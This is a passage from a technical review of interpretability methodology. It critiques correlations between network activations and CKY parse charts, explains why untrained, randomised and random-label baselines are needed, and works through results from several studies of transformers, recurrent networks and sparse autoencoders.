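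They wrote a context-free grammar that follows the hierarchical rule and a regular grammar that follows the linear one, and scored each by Bayes' rule:

log posterior = log prior + log likelihood + a constant

The prior is higher for grammars with fewer and shorter rules, and the likelihood is higher for grammars that make the observed sentences more probable. For comparison, they added a grammar that simply lists every sentence type and a one-state grammar that lets any word type follow any other. A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as article, singular noun, verb. The researchers scored the grammars on two datasets, one with 120 sentence types and one with 12, all compatible with both agreement rules:

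| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of sentences | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

All figures are logarithms, with the constant left out. On the varied dataset, the context-free grammar scores best overall. The regular grammar fits slightly better, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38 because it has to repeat similar patterns in different places. On the small dataset, which has too little repetition to favor the context-free grammar, the one-state grammar scores best.

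The transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from the varied dataset chose the hierarchically correct verb almost 100% of the time. Those trained on the same number of sentences from the small dataset chose it about half the time, showing no preference for either rule.

The context-free grammar's lead depends partly on how well the researchers wrote the competing grammar. When they let a program merge redundant categories in both grammars, the gap on the varied dataset shrank from 229 to 67. The context-free grammar still won under all 49 versions of the prior they tried.

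More seriously, the comparison changes both the type of grammar and the agreement rule. The context-free grammar has the hierarchical rule and the regular grammar has the linear one. But a regular grammar could also follow the hierarchical rule, since there are only 180 sentence types to cover, including those in the test set. In the published examples, the subject is always the first noun, so a network that made the main verb agree with the first noun would also score 100%.

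Ahuja and colleagues describe the link between the simplest grammar and the transformers' behaviour as a correlation, and it rests on two datasets that also differ in variety. A varied dataset for which a regular grammar is simplest would separate the effect of simplicity from that of variety. It already seems that simplicity isn't the only factor. On the small dataset, two-layer transformers followed the linear rule almost perfectly, while those with more than four layers had no preference, although the simplest grammar for the data was the same for both.

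## Agreement between activations and a known hierarchy

The arithmetic and NL Agreement networks have nearly the same grid variance, 0.191 and 0.204. Variance measures how much activations differ from cell to cell, not whether the grid is organised the way its grammar is. Researchers can check this for an artificial grammar because a parsing algorithm such as CKY can work out the correct structure of every string. The CKY chart has one cell for each stretch of the string, so it lines up with the upper triangle of Wei's grid.

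### Filling in a CKY chart

The CKY algorithm needs a grammar in which every rule produces either two categories or a single token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, give a standard recipe for converting a grammar to this form. Rules with three parts get a helper category, and chains such as E → T → F → id collapse, so that id can be an E, a T or an F directly. For the arithmetic grammar, this gives:

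P → + T

M → × F

C → E )

E → E P, or T M, or ( C

T → T M, or ( C

F → ( C

If each of the five tokens counts as a category, there are 11 categories and nine ways to combine two of them, the same totals Wei reports.

For each stretch, the algorithm tries every place to split it in two and checks whether a rule combines a category on the left with one on the right. On id + id × id, it goes like this:

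1. Each id can be an E, a T or an F.
2. Among the two-token stretches, "+ id" is a P and "× id" is an M. The other two match no rule.
3. "id + id" is an E followed by a P, which makes an E. "id × id" is a T followed by an M, which makes both an E and a T. "+ id ×" matches nothing.
4. "+ id × id" is a plus sign followed by a T, so it is a P. "id + id ×" matches nothing.
5. The whole string is an E (the first id) followed by a P (the rest), so it is an E and therefore legal.

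In step 5, the string can't be split into "id + id" and "× id", because an M can only attach to a T and "id + id" is only an E. As a result, multiplication groups before addition in the chart.

In the finished chart, the row gives the first token of the stretch and the column gives the last:

| | id | + | id | × | id |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| id | E, T, F | none | E | none | E |
| + | | + | P | none | P |
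| id | | | E, T, F | none | E, T |
| × | | | | × | M |
| id | | | | | E, T, F |

Wei's main comparison counts a cell as 1 if it contains an E and 0 otherwise, which leaves out most of the chart, including the grouping. An E means only that the cell's tokens would be a legal expression by themselves, so any grammar that allows the same strings would put the E's in the same cells, however it grouped the tokens.

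The T's do reflect the grouping, since "id × id" has a T and "id + id" doesn't. Wei also plots correlations with the other categories for this expression, but they are hard to interpret on a string this short, because a grid that marked exactly the E's would have a correlation of 0.74 with the T's.

### The measured correlations

Wei uses the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none:

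r = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

Here a is the first of the two numbers in a grid cell, and c is the 1 or 0 from the chart. The value r² is the share of the variance that the chart explains.

| Language | Grid variance | r | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 0.101 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.145 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Arithmetic | 0.191 | 0.71 | 50% |
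| NL Agreement | 0.204 | 0.22 | 5% |

NL Agreement has the highest variance of the four languages, but its chart explains only about a twentieth of that variance. Most of the variation in its grid therefore comes from something other than the E's (or their equivalent in that grammar). So the claim that the pattern matches grammatical structure depends mainly on the results for the arithmetic language.

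It isn't entirely clear which strings the arithmetic figure covers. Wei's table pools 200 samples for each language and gives 0.71, while the text gives 0.709 for the single expression id + id × id. Both could be right, but 15 cells from one string would be much weaker evidence than 200 strings. Wei also doesn't specify which strings were used for the ten-seed average of 0.60, which has a standard deviation of 0.10.

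Untrained networks had an average correlation of −0.087 (standard deviation 0.077). These values appear in the text next to the result for the single expression, but the untrained comparison appears with the 200 samples in a figure caption.

### Two tokens are enough

There is a simpler explanation for a high correlation on arithmetic. A flat expression alternates between id and operators, so a stretch of it is itself a legal expression if and only if it starts and ends with id. Whether a cell of the chart contains an E therefore depends only on the first and last tokens of its stretch.

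The grid feeds exactly those two tokens to that cell at every update. A rule that switches a cell on when both its tokens are id would have a correlation of 1 with the chart on every flat expression, without parsing or needing any information from other cells.

Adding more flat strings doesn't help. All flat expressions of the same length have their E's in the same cells, and those with up to twelve tokens come in only six lengths (1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11). If Wei drew the 200 samples the same way as the training data, nearly all of them would have one of these six patterns. Even a fixed template for each length could match them perfectly.

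A correlation of 0.71 doesn't require a pattern as precise as that. Consider the stripes that a two-state machine could produce on id + id × id, with 1s only in the id columns. The nine 1s include all six of the cells with an E. The average of a × c is 6/15 = 0.4, and the means are 0.6 and 0.4, so

r = (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4) / (√0.24 × √0.24) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67

For longer flat expressions, the correlation of such stripes with the chart falls slowly, reaching 0.62 at eleven tokens and then approaching 0.58. Wei's figures of 0.71 for the main network and 0.60 for the ten seeds are in the same range. But the column pattern in Wei's grids weakens as strings get longer, so stripes probably don't fully explain those figures.

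These calculations assume that the correlation covers only the upper triangle, which Wei specifies for the variance but not for the correlation. If the correlation covers the whole grid, the rule that looks for two id's would score 0.75 on id + id × id, because it would also activate cells in the lower triangle, where a CKY chart is empty. Wei reports that the lower triangle mirrors the upper one. A rule that responds to a pair of tokens regardless of their order would produce this symmetry, but a CKY chart would not.

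The bracket languages have a similar shortcut, which switches on every cell whose stretch starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one, without checking whether the brackets match. On ()() this agrees with the chart perfectly. It does worst on fully nested strings, where it also switches on unbalanced stretches like "(()". With six nested pairs, its correlation with the chart is 0.31, the lowest for any legal Dyck-1 string of up to twelve tokens. The trained network's correlation is 0.22, so its grid follows the chart less closely than the shortcut does.

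### What brackets change

The shortcut fails on arithmetic expressions with brackets. In "(id) + id", the stretch "id) + id" starts and ends with id but isn't a legal expression. Both "(id) + id" and "(id" start with an opening bracket and end with id, but only the first is legal. Cells with the same first and last tokens can therefore need different chart entries, so nested strings are the strings that can distinguish parsing from the shortcut.

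A good test would compare two strings that look the same from the point of view of one cell. These two have eleven tokens each:

- (id + id + id + id + id)
- (id + id) + (id + id)

Both strings are legal, and neither nests parentheses more than one level deep, so Wei's main network should classify both correctly. They differ only in the three middle tokens. The relevant cell covers the second token through the second-to-last. Those tokens form an expression in the first string, "id + id + id + id + id", but not in the second, "id + id) + (id + id".

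The cell receives id and id in both strings. One update reaches only two cells in each direction, so every token that can directly affect the cell is also the same. The four-state machine for expressions up to depth 1 would be in the same state at that column in both strings. If the cell settles at a clearly higher activation in the first string than in the second, and this happens for many such pairs, neither the end tokens nor simple stripes could explain the difference. If the activations are the same, the cell isn't recording what the chart records.

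Wei's browser demonstration should be enough to try a few pairs. A full test would run many pairs through both the main network and the one trained on deeper nesting.

### A baseline that includes the tokens

The comparison with untrained networks is evidence that training produced the correlation, but it doesn't distinguish between parsing and the shortcut. Both explanations predict a correlation near zero before training and a high one afterwards. An untrained network's cells receive the right pairs of tokens, but its random weights don't favor a stronger response to two id's than to any other pair. Training on legality does, because every flat legal expression has to start and end with id.

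A more useful baseline would predict each chart entry from the cell's two tokens alone, and then measure how much the activation adds:

gain = accuracy from tokens and activation − accuracy from tokens

This follows *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which developed the approach for language models. Researchers usually trained one probe on a model's activations and another on a baseline, such as the identity of each word, then compared their accuracies. That comparison can miss activations that predict only the part of the answer that the words don't determine. Conditional probing avoids this problem by giving the probe both the activations and the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues used it to show that properties such as part of speech remained accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought.

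On flat expressions, the two end tokens already predict every E perfectly, so the gain would be zero for any network, even one that ran the CKY algorithm without errors. No statistic about these E's can settle the question. On nested strings, the end tokens don't fully predict the E's, so a positive gain would mean that a cell carries information about its stretch beyond those two tokens. A stricter baseline would include all the tokens that can reach the cell in one update, up to five around each end.

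Even a perfect match with the chart wouldn't show that a network runs the CKY algorithm. *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, 2023) describes transformers trained to output the entire chart directly, labelling each stretch of a sentence from the final activations at the stretch's two end tokens. Unlike the raw tokens in Wei's grid, these activations can contain information about the rest of the sentence. On a standard English benchmark, the transformer scored 95.6 out of 100, the same as a comparable parser that runs a version of CKY, and was about twice as fast. But on randomly generated grammars, its accuracy fell as the grammars became more ambiguous. Khalighinejad and colleagues concluded that it was probably not doing anything like CKY.

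### Replacing part of the tree

Another way to separate structure from tokens is to change the tokens while keeping the structure, and then change the structure too. This is easiest with data designed for the purpose. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial grammars in which every string has a tree of the same shape. Each hidden symbol can produce several different groups of symbols on the level below, all equally likely, and no group can come from two different hidden symbols. For example:

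A → b c, or d a

B → c c, or a b

Suppose a string contains "b c", which comes from the hidden symbol A. Replacing it with either "d a" or "a b" changes both tokens, but "d a" also comes from A, while "a b" comes from B. A network that responds only to tokens should respond similarly to both changes. The same test works higher up the tree, where one hidden symbol can cover four or eight tokens.

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, measured the effect of each replacement on a network's activations with

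q = average over strings of ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)

Here x is the original string, x′ is the string after the replacement, and ĥ is the list of standardised activations at one position in one layer. Standardising each activation, by subtracting its average over the data and dividing by its standard deviation, keeps a few units with large variance from dominating the result. The dot stands for cosine similarity, so q is 1 if the replacement changes nothing.

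Interpreting the result requires both replacements:

| What the activations depend on | q, same hidden symbol | q, new hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in that part of the string | 1 | 1 |
| The tokens | low | low |
| The hidden symbol | close to 1 | low |

High similarity under the first replacement is not enough, because a network that ignores that part of the string would also show it.

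In the 2025 experiments, for example, the researchers trained four-layer transformers to predict the last of 16 tokens, using grammars with 24 symbols per level and six possible productions for each hidden symbol. Early in training, q rose to 1 for every replacement except that of the token just before the last one, which was the only token the networks were using at that stage.

As training continued, q dropped for replacements that changed hidden symbols, first for those low in the tree and then for those higher up. Replacements that kept the hidden symbol also lowered q at first, but q then rose back towards 1. So the networks began to use a part of the string, and then became insensitive to which tokens represented its hidden symbol. Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring positions step by step, went through the same stages.

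An earlier version of the test related this change to the amount of training data. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, divided a convolutional network's sensitivity to replacements that keep the hidden symbol by its sensitivity to those that change it. (Their printed formula defines similarities, but the ratio only makes sense if both quantities measure change.) The ratio fell from about 1 to about 0 as the training set grew, and it fell later for symbols higher in the tree. Their theory predicted the sizes at which this would happen:

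training examples needed for level l ≈ v · m^(2l − 1) / (1 − m/v)

where v is the number of symbols per level, m is the number of productions for each hidden symbol, and each production has two parts. With v = 16 and m = 4, each further level needs 16 times as much data. The drops occurred near the predicted sizes, at the same points where the network's predictions improved. Cagnetta and Wyart explain this by how networks could discover hidden symbols in the first place. Groups of tokens that come from the same symbol have the same statistical relationship with the token to be predicted, but a network needs enough examples to detect this, and more for symbols higher up, whose relationship with that token is weaker.

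The 2023 study had used only replacements that keep the hidden symbol, in networks trained to classify strings. It compared the change in a layer's activations with the difference between two unrelated strings:

sensitivity = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Here f is the layer's list of activations and y is an unrelated string. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the networks became insensitive to these replacements at the same training-set size as they learned the task. For a grammar with three levels, eight classes and eight productions per symbol, the formula they fitted gives a size of about 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, out of nearly 17 million possible strings. Activations were insensitive to replacements at one level of the tree from the next layer of the network onwards, so the order of the layers matched the order of the levels.

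This is much stronger evidence of hierarchical representation than a correlation with a chart, but it comes from an easier setting. Every tree has the same shape, so the networks don't have to identify where a group begins or ends, which is most of the problem in arithmetic.

A version of the test could still work on Wei's grid, as long as the replacements keep the string's length so that the cells line up. For example, one could put three different stretches inside a pair of brackets:

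| Stretch | Whole string | Tokens changed | Is the stretch an expression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| id + id + id | (id + id + id) | none | yes |
| (id + id) | ((id + id)) | 5 | yes |
| id) + (id | (id) + (id) | 3 | no |

All three strings are legal, and the network trained on deeper nesting should handle them. If the cell for the stretch follows the tokens, the second string should usually change the cell more than the third does, because all five tokens in the second string's stretch are different. If the cell follows the chart, the second string should leave it nearly the same and the third should change it.

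## Comparison with untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one and can receive the same inputs, but its weights are random. If its activations show the same pattern, learning isn't needed to explain the pattern. Wei's untrained grids had almost no correlation with the CKY chart (−0.087 on average), so the grid's architecture doesn't produce that agreement by itself. But in recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture produces a good deal of order before any training.

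### Recurrent networks sort strings by their endings

Researchers often find clusters among a recurrent network's internal states and interpret each cluster as a state of a finite-state machine that the network has learned. In 1999, Christiansen and Chater trained recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in languages with increasingly complex recursion. They found that the hidden units had some useful organisation even before training, and they called this the networks' "architectural bias". They suggested comparing a network's states before and after training. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this work and explain where the organisation comes from.

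The explanation is that an untrained recurrent network is usually a contraction, meaning that each update brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, discuss a rule simple enough to work through by hand:

new state = ρ × old state + (1 − ρ) × input

Suppose there are two symbols, with a = 0 and b = 1, and ρ is 1/3. If the state starts between 0 and 1, it stays there, and the last two symbols determine roughly where it ends up:

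| String ends in | Final state is between |
|---|---|
| aa | 0 and 0.11 |
| ba | 0.22 and 0.33 |
| ab | 0.67 and 0.78 |
| bb | 0.89 and 1 |

Each time two strings have the same next symbol, the distance between their states shrinks to a third of what it was. Two strings that end in the same five symbols therefore have final states within 1/243 of each other, however different their beginnings. A plot of the states would show two clusters, each made of two smaller clusters, and so on, even though no part of the rule was learned.

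The same holds for real networks with small enough weights. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that such networks are contractions if they use a squashing function, and that a machine that remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols can approximate them as closely as desired. Researchers usually start training from small weights, so we should expect clusters of this kind at the start.

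This may explain why the parity network that Delétang and colleagues trained grouped its states by the last symbol as well as by the running parity. The architecture could account for the grouping by last symbol but not for the grouping by parity. Under the rule above, starting from 0.5, abb and bbb end at 0.91 and 0.98, in the same small cluster, although abb has an even number of b's and bbb has an odd number.

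Clusters that exist before training can also be useful. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková ran untrained networks with 16 recurrent units over a sequence and divided the resulting states into at most 300 clusters. They counted which symbol followed each cluster in the training data and used the counts to predict new symbols, leaving the networks' weights random.

One sequence recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols. The other consisted of strings from a context-free language with two kinds of nested brackets, in which 1 and 2 open and 3 and 4 close:

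R → 1 R 3, or 2 R 4, or nothing

The score is the average negative logarithm, to base 4, of the probability given to the symbol that came next. Perfect prediction scores 0, and treating all four symbols as equally likely scores 1.

| Predictor | Laser | Nested brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Model that looks only at recent symbols | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
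| Best possible | not known | 0.477 |

On the laser data, the untrained networks' clusters account for 97% of the trained networks' improvement over a score of 1. On the brackets, they account for two thirds. To gain the remaining third, the networks had to learn something about nesting, because recent symbols alone aren't enough to tell which bracket has to close next. Tiňo and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a trained recurrent network's performance with both of the first two rows. A researcher who compared it only with guessing would credit training with much that the architecture and a table of counts can do.

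### Position in transformers

Transformers process tokens in parallel, so most receive a signal that marks each token's position. Some language models work well without this signal. They use causal attention, in which each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions.

In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a network carries information about position before training. They froze a transformer at its random starting weights, gave it sequences of 512 random vectors and trained a probe to predict each vector's position. Always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 positions. The probe did better, and its error fell as the number of layers grew.

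The information comes from the variance of the attention output. With small random weights, each position gives nearly equal attention to every position it can access. The output at position m is therefore close to an average of m random vectors, and averaging m independent numbers divides their variance by m. In the first layer this gives

variance at position m ≈ d²σ⁴ / m

where d is the number of units and σ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. For d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the variance is about 0.094 at the first position, 0.0094 at the tenth and 0.0002 at the five hundredth. If every position could attend to the whole sequence, each would average the same number of vectors and the variance would be the same everywhere.

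Chi and colleagues also examined a fully trained model. Its lowest layer still followed the predicted decline closely, while the higher layers did not. The random network shows the same fall in variance on meaningless input, so the fall in the trained model's lowest layer does not by itself show that words later in a text are easier to predict.

Averaging also makes nearby positions similar. Suppose position k holds the plain average of the first k vectors and a later position n holds the average of the first n. If the vectors are at right angles and equally long, the cosine similarity of the two averages is √(k/n). This is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, but 0.71 for positions 10 and 20.

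Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, studied six-layer transformers trained on four tasks that depend on position, such as reversing a string of digits. They compared pairs of earlier positions and measured the fraction of pairs in which the nearer position was more similar to the current one. If the order were random, this fraction would be about 0.5.

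| Task | Untrained, layer 1 | Untrained, layer 6 | Trained, layer 1 | Trained, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Reversing digits | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Finding a digit | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reporting a new order | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training weakened the pattern on every task. One network scored 0.99 before training and 0.83 after. Without the untrained score for comparison, the 0.83 could easily be mistaken for evidence of a learned code for position.

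A network can still learn to use a pattern that arises by default. The trained networks solved tasks that require position, and they had no separate position signal, so they had to get position from something that causal attention provides. Zuo and colleagues claim only that the similarities could in principle allow a network to reconstruct positions.

Position also affects how strongly a token can influence the output. Language models often use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at either end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) measured how much each of 2,048 positions influences the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers, when all its weights are random. The influence was already U-shaped, high at both ends and low in the middle, and the paper traces this mathematically to causal attention combined with connections that carry each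 layer's input forward. This is good evidence that the architecture produces the bias before the model has learned anything from how people write. It doesn't show how much of a trained model's difficulty comes from that initial bias, since training could strengthen it or partly undo it.

### A test with a hundred random networks

Whether a trained network beats an untrained one depends partly on which untrained network it is up against, since random weights vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares the trained network with many random ones:

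1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and measure it on the trained network.
2. Create B random networks with the same architecture.
3. Repeat the entire analysis on each of them, including training a new probe.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

Suppose the probe gets 75% on the trained network, and 3 of 100 random networks reach 75% or more. Then p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04, which is below the usual 5% threshold. The added 1s count the trained network itself. If 30 random networks reach 75% or more, p is about 0.31. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be one more random draw, and its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the 101. The chance of ranking first would be 1/101, so that is the smallest p-value possible with 100 random networks. With 20, the smallest is 1/21, just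 under 5%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three findings, with 100 random networks for each:

| Property | Trained network | Result against guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | BERT | all layers far above | no layer significantly above |
| Part of speech | BERT | all layers above | only the middle layers above |
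| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | far above, even from the embeddings | final layers clearly above |

BERT is an early language model from Google. Its sentiment probes used 1,000 sentences and its part-of-speech probes used 500.

Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. A random network still passes on some information about its input words, so a probe can learn that traces of "awful" go with bad reviews. The test measures how much the trained network adds to this. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers but didn't become significant. Part of speech has the same problem, because it can usually be told from the word itself. The paper suggests that a useful contrast would be a property a probe can't read directly from the tokens.

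Testing each layer separately requires a stricter threshold. For the 12 layers of BERT's standard version, the simplest correction would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.004. No result could pass with 100 random networks, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and at least 239 networks would be needed. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random network requires only one test, so fewer random networks are enough.

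The result for places is harder to interpret because the random networks in that test kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45), and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained network's final layers did better than those on the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, and the paper concludes that the model learned to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain.

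That gap doesn't establish the conclusion, though. Random layers lose information, so a trained network that only passed the embeddings along, scoring 45%, would also beat 38%. To support the claim that later layers add something, the trained network would have to beat 45%. The embeddings were also trained, so the baseline already contains some geography that the model learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

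Random baselines for sparse autoencoders can randomise either the autoencoder, as Korznikov and colleagues did, or the language model underneath. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took the second approach. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

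- The model with its original starting weights, before any training.
- The model with all its weights replaced by random ones. The new weights in each table had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, except that the trained embeddings stayed in place, as did the weights that turn the last layer's activations into predicted words.
- The trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh noise every time the token appeared.

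The last version served as a check that the scores could be low at all.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each feature, they gave another language model passages in which the feature was strongly active, and the model wrote a description of the feature. The model then received passages with certain words marked and judged, from the description, whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. Guessing would score 0.5.

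In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped from layer to layer, while the version with noise scored close to chance. Explained variance and other standard measures also separated the noise version from the others better than they separated the trained version from the randomised ones. In the smallest model, however, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

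The trained and untrained networks had different kinds of features. In a model that had never been trained, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about coaches, training equipment or running shoes. In a fully randomised model, another responded to "Stark" in the names of a town, a lighting company and a film character. These features are easy to describe accurately because each responds to a single token. A feature in the trained model responded to several words in passages about economic development, which requires more than recognising one token.

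Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is token w's share of a feature's total activation in the passages where the feature is most active. A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the randomised models it tended to stay low. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because the version with noise also had it, with features spread over many unrelated tokens. Only the trained models had features that combined high entropy with accurate descriptions. The researchers call entropy a preliminary measure of how abstract a feature is, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

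Why would a random model have describable features at all? One possible reason is that the embeddings already have the structure that autoencoders look for. If a token's embedding is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, then multiplying it by a random table of weights gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries of z are active, and only the directions have changed. Small simulations suggested that a random network can also make its activations sparser than its inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. The result with noise shows that describable features depend heavily on the input, since even a fully trained model had few of them when tokens no longer had consistent embeddings.

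By the same reasoning, random networks should do worse when the interesting properties don't correspond to single tokens. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess networks, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight attacking two pieces at once involves several squares, so no single input token corresponds to it.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a clear separation, using small groups of a language model's raw dimensions instead of an autoencoder. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and a feature counts as found at 0.75:

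| Model | Average score, random weights | Average score, trained | Features found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.84 | 11 of 175 |

The random models still score above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between embeddings that survive random layers. It tested only one random version of each model. A single random network can't give a p-value below 1/2 by the formula above, so the evidence is the size of the gaps and their presence in all three models. The gaps are between 0.16 and 0.19, which is probably much larger than the variation between sets of random weights. A few more random versions would confirm this.

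### Which weights to randomise

The three findings in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and the four altered Pythia models already involve several kinds of baseline. They keep different things fixed, so they answer different questions:

| Baseline | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own starting weights | architecture and starting point | What did training change? |
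| New starting weights | architecture and usual weight size | Would a typical untrained network show the pattern? |
| Random weights of the trained size | architecture and trained weight size | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, or only their size? |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | also what the model learned about each token | Do the later layers add anything? |
| One random block in a trained network | all other blocks | Does the pattern depend on this block? |
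| Randomly rotated activations | distances between activations | Does the pattern depend on particular units? |

The first two are more alike than the others, but not the same. *Transformers Are Born Biased* reports that random weights push the activations for different texts towards a common direction, which depends only on the random draw. Enough of this effect survives training that a method called SeedPrint can distinguish models that differ only in their starting weights. A pattern that a trained network shares with its own starting weights, but not with other untrained networks, may be a trace of those weights. In that case, a test that used only new starting weights would wrongly count the pattern as learned.

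Weight size matters most when the measurement is a variance. In Chi and colleagues' formula, the variance of the attention output is proportional to σ⁴, so doubling every weight multiplies it by 16. Training could therefore change the activation variance greatly by making the weights larger, even if the network learned nothing in particular. Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights of the trained size resembled the trained model more than models with the original starting weights did, and they suspect that weight size is the reason. Weight size can also remove a pattern as well as create one. Zuo and colleagues found that the similarity between nearby positions disappeared when the starting weights were much larger than usual.

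Wei's grid variance is a good example of a measurement that needs the third baseline. If σ in the update rule is the usual logistic function, it turns an input of 0 into 0.5. With small random weights, all the inputs are close to 0, so every cell settles near 0.5 and the variance is almost zero on any string. An untrained grid would then look flat whatever the architecture tends to do with larger weights. Random weights of the trained size would push many cells towards 0 or 1. If such grids also had variances near 0.19, the arithmetic network's 0.191 would need no explanation beyond the size of its weights. (The nearly flat a\*b\* grid counts somewhat against this, unless training left that network with much smaller weights.)

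Matching the mean and variance of each weight matrix doesn't match how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Trained weights often stretch a few directions far more than the rest, while independent random weights stretch them more evenly. A pattern that depends on a few dominant directions would be missing from this baseline, even if those directions were unrelated to the task.

Rotation takes little compute because it needs no new run of the network, and it is useful for testing a claim that one particular unit carries a property. It can't test whether the property is present at all, because a rotation changes nothing for a linear probe that can weight all the units freely, since its weights can be rotated to compensate.

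### Effects that any training would produce

A trained network that beats all 100 random ones has a p-value of 0.0099, which is good evidence that its weights are not a random draw, but that would be true after training on anything. The test rejects the claim that training made no difference. It doesn't show whether training on this task, with this structure, made the difference, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

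A network trained to sort photographs into three real categories can form a triangle of clusters, a pattern called neural collapse. Untrained networks don't have this triangle, so the trained network would probably score higher than all of them. But training on random groups of photographs produces the same triangle, so the higher score would not be evidence that the network had learned anything about the categories.

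Likewise, a comparison with untrained grids can't show whether Wei's correlation with the CKY chart comes from parsing or from the two-token shortcut, because a grid would need training to do either.

The comparison needs networks trained on something else. Adding more untrained networks doesn't help, because none of them has been through training. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve equations from physics, uses five untrained networks and adds networks trained on other equations.

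*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses the two kinds of comparison for different purposes. It measures how well small language models' activations predict recordings of people's neural responses to language. Comparing trained models with models that have random weights shows whether training improves the predictions beyond what the architecture, tokenization and fitting achieve on their own. The main comparison is between models trained on simple stories and models trained on computer code, because both go through the same training and evaluation. If the story-trained models predict the recordings better, the difference must come from their training data, which no number of random models could show.

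## Random labels and surrogate data

Comparing networks can help explain where a pattern in the activations came from, but it doesn't show how much of a result is due to the analysis. A probe is itself a trained model, and with enough capacity it can memorise its training labels. Researchers test for this by training the probe on random labels. They can also replace the activations with surrogate data, which keep chosen simple regularities of the real data and are otherwise random. With either method, the conclusion depends on what the randomisation keeps.

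### What a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang designed their random-label tasks for probes on ELMo, an early language model that produces a list of activations for every word in a sentence. One real task was to name each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags and about 40,000 training sentences. In the random version, every word keeps one randomly drawn tag in both the training and the test sentences. Common tags come up more often in the draw, so that the random labels are about as frequent as the real ones. Hewitt and Liang then train a new probe of the same design on these labels and compare the two accuracies. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

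selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

These are the results in percent for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

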